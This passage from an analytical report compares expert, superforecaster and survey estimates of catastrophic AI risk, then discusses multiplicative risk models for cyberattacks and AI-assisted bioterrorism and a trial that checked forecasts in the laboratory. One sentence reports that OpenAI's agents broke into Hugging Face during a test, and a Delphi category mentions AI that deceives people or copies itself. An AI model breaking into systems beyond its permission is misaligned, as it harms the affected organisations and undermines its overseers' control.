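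A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. If AI can cause extinction this century only when AGI arrives by 2070, dividing the first row by the second gives the implied chance of AGI by then, which is about 23% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. The two groups differ more on how dangerous AGI would be once it existed, with estimates of 1% and 6%.

Timing looks more important in the other rows. The gap is only threefold when forecasters assume an economic boom, and smaller still when the deadline is 2200. But the experts' figures come from about two dozen people, and it isn't obvious why they thought extinction half as likely after a boom as after AGI, since both assumptions describe a world that AI has transformed. The superforecasters gave the same answers under both assumptions.

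The later survey's wording also complicates the comparison. As Hadshar quotes it, the question was about human extinction and did not specify that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was also 1%. Some of the rise from 0.225% may therefore reflect pandemics and nuclear war, in which case they were even less worried about AGI than the table suggests.

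On the other hand, the assumption about 2070 may be too mild. Someone who now expects AGI in 2030 has to consider 70 years with it before 2100, and perhaps much less time to prepare. The superforecasters' estimate tripled when FRI moved the deadline from 2100 to 2200, so the length of exposure evidently mattered to them. FRI didn't ask about AGI by 2030, so the 2022 answers can't show how much such an early arrival would have changed the estimates.

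Fast progress on tests is also imperfect evidence that AGI is near. Epoch AI cites two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about when AGI will arrive largely because they disagree about what a high test score means. Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away, a view that doesn't require slow progress on the tests. Similarly, a superforecaster could admit she was wrong about MATH and still doubt that the tests measure what would make AI dangerous.

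### Forecasts over 25 years

Superforecasters have no scored record over several decades, and older long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy points out. Tetlock's earlier research is a useful exception. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists for probabilities of political events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these questions could be scored in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

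The forecasters estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Those in the 1997 group also predicted where borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and his co-authors chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known causes, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. India, Pakistan and North Korea later declared themselves nuclear powers. Borders changed or regions seceded in nine of the 40 cases in the 1997 group's second set of forecasts.

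Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other participants, on the 0-to-1 version of the scale. Their main advantage was in telling likely proliferators from unlikely ones. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against the other participants' 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation.

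Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied, since alarm makes a field look important. The proliferation specialists did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than everyone else did. This is only a weak reason not to dismiss AI experts' high estimates as a professional habit, because the study had just four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts against hypothetical histories. The specialists' advantage grew when they assumed Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and vanished when they assumed there had been a nuclear war.

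The answer scale limits what the study can show about very unlikely events. It went up in steps of ten percentage points, and participants were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. Someone who thought an event had a 4% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance. On that scale, the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe would become zero and the experts' 12% would become 10%.

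The study undermines the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. Whether it supports either group's view of AI depends on whether an AI catastrophe is more like nuclear proliferation, where specialists knew which warning signs to watch, or border disputes, where their knowledge didn't help. It may resemble neither, since no AI catastrophe has happened that forecasters could learn from.

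### Why small probabilities are so hard to check

Even a perfect scale and a long wait would reveal little about forecasts near zero, because testing them takes so many questions. If 300 independent disasters each have a probability *p*, the chance that none of them happens is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If a forecaster called 300 possible disasters extremely unlikely and none happened, her record would rule out only true probabilities above roughly 1%, with 95% confidence. If each disaster independently had a 1% chance of happening, she would see none about 5% of the time. If each had a one in 200 chance, she would see none 22% of the time.

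Organisers would also struggle to find 300 independent disasters to ask about. A great war could cause a famine, a pandemic and an economic collapse, and a question repeated every year has much the same answer each time. Three hundred questions about linked events may provide no more information than a few dozen about unrelated ones.

In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that there would be no AI catastrophe by 2030, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs by then, the superforecasters will have given the outcome 1.003 times the probability that the experts did. If none occurs by 2100, the ratio will be 97.87 to 88, or about 1.11. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should then be only about 53% confident that the superforecasters had the better forecast.

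The Olympiad result was far more informative, because the experts gave it 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. Another question of this kind is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A positive answer would favour the experts by nine to one, and a negative one would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to one. But either answer would be evidence about how soon AGI arrives, and the two groups could still disagree about whether it was likely to kill anyone.

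## What panels and surveys said in 2025 and 2026

The tournament's participants made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared. FRI has since set up a standing panel that can revise its forecasts as AI changes, and other researchers have surveyed risk specialists, machine-learning researchers and people who work on AI safety. These groups' estimates of the chance of a terrible outcome range from less than one in 1,000 to one in four. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

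### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, and FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. About once a month it sends them a new set of questions, called a wave, and some people miss one. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts (97 research staff from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

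Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts were computer scientists, and more than a third worked at think tanks. An economist on the panel may be an expert on how firms adopt new technology but know very little about engineered diseases. LEAP's expert median therefore comes from a broader group than the 2022 median, which was based on 30 AI specialists.

A standing panel can show whether opinions are changing if the organisers repeat their questions and the same people keep answering. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question on its panel, LEAP, in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when it asked again how much AI would affect society by 2040. Most waves cover new subjects, so LEAP can't yet supply the long series of risk estimates that a regulator would want.

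Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who advises LEAP and co-wrote its founding paper, considers the project extremely valuable but doubts that anyone can usefully forecast extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and his co-author point out that most quantitative forecasts policymakers see come from a tested model or method, whereas estimates of existential risk do not. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which it can get only from the forecaster. LEAP's panellists do write down their reasons, but a written argument that AI is dangerous rarely explains why the probability is 5% rather than 1%.

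### Catastrophe in a slow world and a fast one

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the panel's ninth wave. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios that the panellists had to imagine. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

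If progress is slow, the median expert gives AI a 0.08% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. FRI describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which matches the figures for 2050 and 2100. The increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, but the starting figure is so small that the ratio means little.

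The experts were describing two worlds that may differ in many ways besides the speed of AI progress, so their forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. If they think rapid progress will mostly happen where governments are careless or companies are racing, some of the extra risk comes from the carelessness and the racing. Their written comments do support a causal link between speed and risk, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about what would happen next, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

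FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share is roughly 30%, which, with an AI risk of 2%, implies a total of nearly 7%. The experts therefore seem to expect a risk of about 5% from other causes in both worlds. This is rough arithmetic on medians, but it suggests that they don't expect advanced AI to change the other dangers much.

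However, the panellists disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated nuclear war and pandemics as separate risks. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, the first group would probably blame AI and the second might not. Two people who expected the same future could therefore report different probabilities.

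### Does the gap of 2022 persist?

Superforecasters still see less danger than experts do, but the gap is much smaller than in 2022. The Greek news site insider.gr's version of a Bloomberg article gives both groups' medians that don't assume a particular rate of AI progress. The experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the superforecasters' were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The experts' figure for 2100 is about twice the superforecasters', down from nearly six times in 2022 (12% against 2.13%). Both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, which would put the superforecasters somewhere near 5% by 2100.

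Nearly all of the narrowing for 2100 comes from lower expert estimates. This is probably due more to who was recruited than to anyone changing their mind. The 2022 experts included many people who worked on existential risk or had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's include dozens of economists. FRI would have to ask the 2022 experts the new question to find out whether they had become less worried.

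The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though only about half as much time remained. They may have been reacting to four years of faster progress than they had expected. But the increase is weak evidence of a real shift, because people are bad at estimating such small probabilities and LEAP's superforecasters are not all the same people as the tournament's.

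Superforecasters consider serious harm from AI likely. FRI asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

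The superforecasters were more worried than the experts on this question. Any catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also kill at least 50 people, so dividing the 2050 probability of an AI catastrophe by that of an AI disaster gives the chance that a world with at least one disaster also suffers a catastrophe. That chance is about 3% for the experts (2% divided by 62%) and 1.3% for the superforecasters (0.88% divided by 70%). Their remaining disagreement is therefore about how often a disaster grows into a catastrophe or is followed by one. Some of the less worried panellists doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe alone. One wrote that the most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

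### What the low estimates take for granted

A reader who commented on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect regulation to prevent a disaster. A government that took such an estimate as a reason not to regulate would undermine the assumption behind it.

The median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP's panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. FRI did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. LEAP's scenarios specify only how capable AI becomes, so a regulator who wanted to know the risk without new rules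 would have to ask for that estimate separately.

The survey also closed about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, an incident that alarmed many people who had paid little attention to AI safety. The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, asked about AI's benefits, so it does not show whether the panel has become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. The panel thus associates rapid progress with both a higher risk of catastrophe and large gains in health, and a regulator deciding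 how much risk to accept would want to see both.

Philip Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a newer project that uses AI systems as forecasters. As Harford (2026) describes it in *The problem with P(doom)*, AIRO covers disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of humanity. Its AI forecasters put the chance of AI causing the worst of these at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The estimates from both of LEAP's groups fall within those limits, so AIRO doesn't favour either group. Harford likes the range of disasters because people can observe the smaller losses, which might teach them something about the larger ones. Asking about disasters of different sizes would also show whether forecasters take size into account, as some apparently failed to do when asked about nuclear war.

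### A vote share reported as a probability

Anyone who wants a single risk estimate from LEAP's scenario forecasts has to weight each scenario by its probability. When FRI launched the panel in November 2025, it seemed to have supplied the weights. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally told readers that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. That leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were, say, 4% in the moderate world, the total would be

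0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 4.8%.

But FRI had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A predicted vote share is different from a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that he will win.

Suppose Greta and Hugo both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. Greta is sure that progress will be moderate, but she expects 23% of the panel to be easily impressed and vote for "rapid". Hugo thinks there is a 23% chance of breakthroughs so obvious that every panellist will vote for "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. If FRI scores him by his squared error, his best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%. They give the same answer even though Greta thinks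 rapid progress has almost no chance of winning the vote and Hugo gives it a 23% chance. Hugo might also have misunderstood the task and answered 0%, the most likely vote share.

FRI asked about a later vote because no instrument can measure whether AI progress has been "rapid", whereas organisers can score predictions of a vote and reward accurate forecasters. The method is related to reciprocal scoring and has the same weakness: it measures beliefs about other people. One of the report's co-authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the panel's verdict stands in for the truth. After further criticism from readers, FRI changed the wording in early December. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

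The error doesn't affect the Wave 9 medians, because FRI asked for those probabilities directly. But the 4.8% above has no firm basis, even though it happens to be close to the experts' own 5%. If the true chance of rapid progress were 5% and the difference went to the moderate scenario, the same calculation would give about 3.7%.

Critics also objected to the content of the slow scenario, which was already quite ambitious in the first wave. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower scenario to choose. The co-author replied that "best match" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Either way, the experts' 2% for a slow world isn't an estimate of the risk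 from AI that stops improving.

Another complaint about FRI's summaries comes from Good Judgment, whose *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the short post about LEAP's fifth wave leaves a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, because the post said that AI would soon outperform the superforecasters whose predictions the company sells. Still, a regulator who plans to rely on a panel's figure would be wise to read the exact question behind it.

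### Twenty-four risks, rated by specialists

Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The participants stayed anonymous throughout, unlike those in the 2022 tournament.

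The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A harm could count as catastrophic because of deaths, financial losses, or damage that is hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The published figure is the average number of points experts gave to the catastrophic level.

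Of the 18 risks that reached a probability of 10% by late 2030 without new safeguards, "dangerous capabilities" ranked highest at 21.5%. This category covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21%, then concentration of power at 18% and competition between developers at 16.6%. Practical safeguards would reduce the probability to 7% for competition and to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, but no risk fell below 5%.

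Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each estimate comes from between 34 and 163 people. This is sensible if knowledge improves the estimates, but it also means that the people who judged each danger had often chosen to work on it. Some experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than others in their field. They also note that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting.

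Saeri and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting websites. This is a loose standard for a regulator, because estimates of 2% and 20% would also meet it. Their warning that 10% is only a convenient reference level is more convincing, because a small change in the definition of "catastrophic" could move several risks above or below it.

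### Machine-learning researchers and safety leaders

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger population four times since 2016. Its methods *FAQ* says misunderstandings make the surveys look less robust than they are. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

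The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The median doubled while the mean hardly moved. People asked for such a probability tend to choose round numbers, and a median that sits between two common answers can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If slightly more of them had said 5%, the median would have been lower and would not have doubled. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried in 2024, but the mean is a better measure of how much.

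The researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania reports that a quarter of them said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that an outsider can't defer to the experts here, because they have no consensus.

Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers who worry about AI risk may have been more likely to do so. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 34% of everyone invited, compared with 51% of respondents, and the true median would be below 10%. The survey probably also reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts searched.

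Wording mattered in this survey too. The researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date moved to 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 56-year difference is hard to justify, and AI Impacts says the reason for its size is unclear. The researchers' estimates of extinction risk may be no more consistent.

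A group's estimate can depend almost entirely on who is in it. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the talks. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The audience was not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

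In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most people who thought the risk negligible would have chosen another career and would not have been invited. One reader of the results also complained that the organisers favoured a particular school of thought within AI safety.

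These 59 people know the arguments well, and their answers are a fair record of what the field's leaders believe, but the answers can't show what a well-informed person without a prior commitment would conclude. The respondents also didn't all answer the same question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which he thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no present-day humans were around.

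### The figures side by side

The table lists medians unless it says otherwise.

| Event | Deadline | Condition | Respondents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow AI progress | LEAP experts | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid AI progress | LEAP experts | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | LEAP experts | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
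| AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | None | LEAP superforecasters | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 | None | AIRO's AI systems | Under 0.5% / under 5% |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | 62% / 70% / 35% |
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | No new safeguards | Delphi experts | 21.5% (mean) |
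| The same | Late 2030 | Practical safeguards | Delphi experts | 12% (mean) |
| AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None | Machine-learning researchers | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 59 safety leaders | 25% (mean 34%) |

Only the first five rows concern the same event. The safety leaders' 25% is five times the LEAP experts' 5% for the same deadline, but the 25% also covers disasters unrelated to AI and futures in which nobody dies.

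### Why two panels seem to contradict each other

LEAP's forecasts for the smaller event imply a chance of about 15% by 2031, which can be compared with the Delphi study's figure. LEAP's experts gave the event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, and 0.62 × 0.25 is about 15%. This is an approximation because the product of two medians needn't equal the median expert's own answer.

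The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause catastrophic harm by a date about a year earlier than LEAP's. Their death threshold was 20,000 times higher than LEAP's, and their monetary threshold was the same. Judged by those thresholds, LEAP's event should be more likely, yet its probability is lower.

The conflict gets worse when the other risks are included. Even if all the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks are not independent, since a virus designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that experts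 think it is high.

A worldwide collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic on the Delphi study's scale, but in LEAP it would count only if it killed people or destroyed property. This difference could easily explain the high ratings for concentration of power and false information.

LEAP also asked about an *event*, whereas the Delphi experts judged the harm from each risk over five years and could reasonably have added up many small losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already did more damage than that every year. A risk that costs $20 billion a year reaches $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. Cybercrime could reach that total even if AI progress is slow. In that scenario, LEAP's experts expect Americans to report losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, or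 roughly $170 billion for 2026 to 2030 if losses rise steadily in between. AI would be responsible for only part of this, but a Delphi expert who attributed most of it to AI could call the outcome catastrophic and almost certain, while a LEAP expert who accepted the same figures could still see no qualifying event.

These differences explain less in the case of dangerous capabilities, where people probably have sudden disasters in mind. The averaging method may matter more there, because the Delphi figures are means, which a worried minority can pull upwards, while LEAP's are medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was 1.8 times the median. If the same ratio held here, the Delphi mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 12%, below LEAP's 15%.

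The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give 20 to each, and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe without believing it. Dividing 100 points also makes it awkward to express a probability as small as one in 10,000. This may be why no risk fell below 5% even with safeguards, although the list includes familiar problems such as discrimination.

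Lastly, the Delphi experts specialise in AI risk and rated their own subjects, while LEAP's panel includes many people who study AI for other reasons. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap this explains, because the two studies also differ in format, type of average and definition. Researchers could separate these effects by giving a random half of LEAP's panel the Delphi question, with its five levels and 100 points, and the other half LEAP's own question.

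## Asking panels about single steps towards a catastrophe

Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 has combined guesses about technology, criminals, governments and luck into one number. Other people can't tell which guess affects the number most, and they can learn little about whether it is right by testing an AI model. Researchers can instead describe one route to harm, split it into steps, ask a panel about each step, and multiply the answers. So far they have mostly done this for deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, where the steps are fairly easy to list.

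### Multiplying the answers

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack on hospitals. For each of four factors, a panel gives a best guess and a range that it is 90% confident contains the true value:

| Factor | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try it | 30 | 10 to 90 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 1.3 to 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 1% to 9% |
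| Damage per success | $10 million | $3.3 million to $30 million |

The best guesses multiply to $36 million a year, but biases multiply too. If the panel guesses each of the four factors 50% too high, the result is about five times too high, because 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.

The range for the total depends on whether the errors are related. Each true value could be three times higher or lower than the best guess. When the errors are independent, some of them usually cancel. If they also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then *n* factors that are each uncertain by a multiple of *k* give a product that is uncertain by a multiple of

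*k*^√*n*.

If the errors are independent, the multiple here is 3² = 9, so the yearly damage is probably between $4 million and $324 million. If the errors always go in the same direction, the multiple is 3⁴ = 81, and the range runs from about $0.4 million to $2.9 billion. The average damage also rises, from about $90 million to $1.3 billion, because the worst outcomes become much worse. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence could underestimate the average damage more than tenfold, even if the panel had judged each factor well.

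With AI, related errors are likely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Doubling the number of factors from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current risk models assume that the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. But estimating the links would require more numbers that the panel may not know, so Jackson and colleagues see a strong practical case for using few factors.

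Steps can also depend on each other because some attackers are better than others. Suppose an attack has three stages. Half of the groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the three averages suggests that 12.5% of attacks succeed. In fact 36.5% succeed, nearly all of them by skilled groups. The panel would get this right if it judged each stage only for attackers who had passed the earlier ones, because the correct answers would then be 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to about 36.5%. But panelists can easily forget that the attackers who reach the last stage are mostly skilled.

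### A model of bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applies the method to lone attackers who might engineer a virus. He multiplies six factors: the number of people with suitable means, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also manage it in practice, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. His evidence includes past terrorist plots, education statistics, interviews and surveys.

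He compares the present with a future in which AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. In that future, a controlled trial would find that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
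| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths if there is one | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | The same |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is because Righetti assumes that a graduate with such help would still be only a fifth as likely to attempt an attack as someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. This assumption about motive affects the answer a good deal, and no test of an AI model can check it.

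The table also shows that errors partly cancel. Multiplying the low ends of the baseline ranges for the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths gives 20 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 140,000. Righetti's computer simulation, which draws random values for the factors thousands of times, gives a much narrower but still very wide range, because it rarely draws both low ends or both high ends together. He values the additional 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, the amount that OpenAI uses to define severe harm. At the same value per life, the range for total deaths with AI coaching is about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion.

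Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic were 0.1% without the AI coaching and 0.6% with it. This sixfold increase is close to Righetti's own, which suggests people may find it easier to agree on how much AI multiplies a risk than on the risk itself. But the reviewers had just read his reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

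### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

Some of Righetti's evidence came from a larger study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They changed one step at a time instead of multiplying a chain of steps. They asked participants to assume that AI had reached a certain ability, and recorded how their estimates of the total risk changed. The medians below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

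| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards included measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought the safeguards would remove almost 90% of the added risk.

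The troubleshooting test oddly got a higher estimate than the influenza scenario, even though an AI that has already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus seems more alarming than one that has done well on a test. The participants may have treated both as signs of a serious increase without distinguishing much between them. If so, the roughly fivefold increase is informative, but the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% isn't.

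Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, months after the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The experts' median estimates of the risk were 1.5% if AI has this ability and 0.3% overall. Together, these imply at most a 20% chance that AI has the ability, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This calculation is only approximate for medians, but it suggests that someone who accepted both estimates should have become much more worried after the test.

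### A forecast checked in the laboratory

A panel that forecasts a single step may learn within months whether it was right. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe such a case. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use the internet alone and others to use the internet and the language models of mid-2025. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks:

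| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no measurable difference. If the two groups of novices were about equal in size, five people succeeded without the models and four with them. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may help more.

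The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy. The superforecasters had the lowest medians in more than 75% of random resamples of the data, so the ranking is likely but far from certain.

In the two biological studies, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, then overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Both errors make sense if a high test score doesn't reliably predict practical help. A panel that raises its estimate of risk whenever a model passes a test could therefore exaggerate the danger.

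Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the success rate led to an estimate about double the initial 0.3%. Other obstacles would remain, such as the small number of people who want to cause an epidemic.

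This survey took place after o3 had matched the virologists, but its first median for 2028 was 0.3%, below the 1.5% that the earlier panel had forecast for that situation. The new definition was, if anything, slightly wider, because it also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different samples, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about the test or may have expected companies to add safeguards. People may also overreact when a researcher asks them to imagine one dramatic change. A regulator who has a conditional forecast would do well to ask the panel again once the condition comes true.

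### From hacking contests to cyber risk

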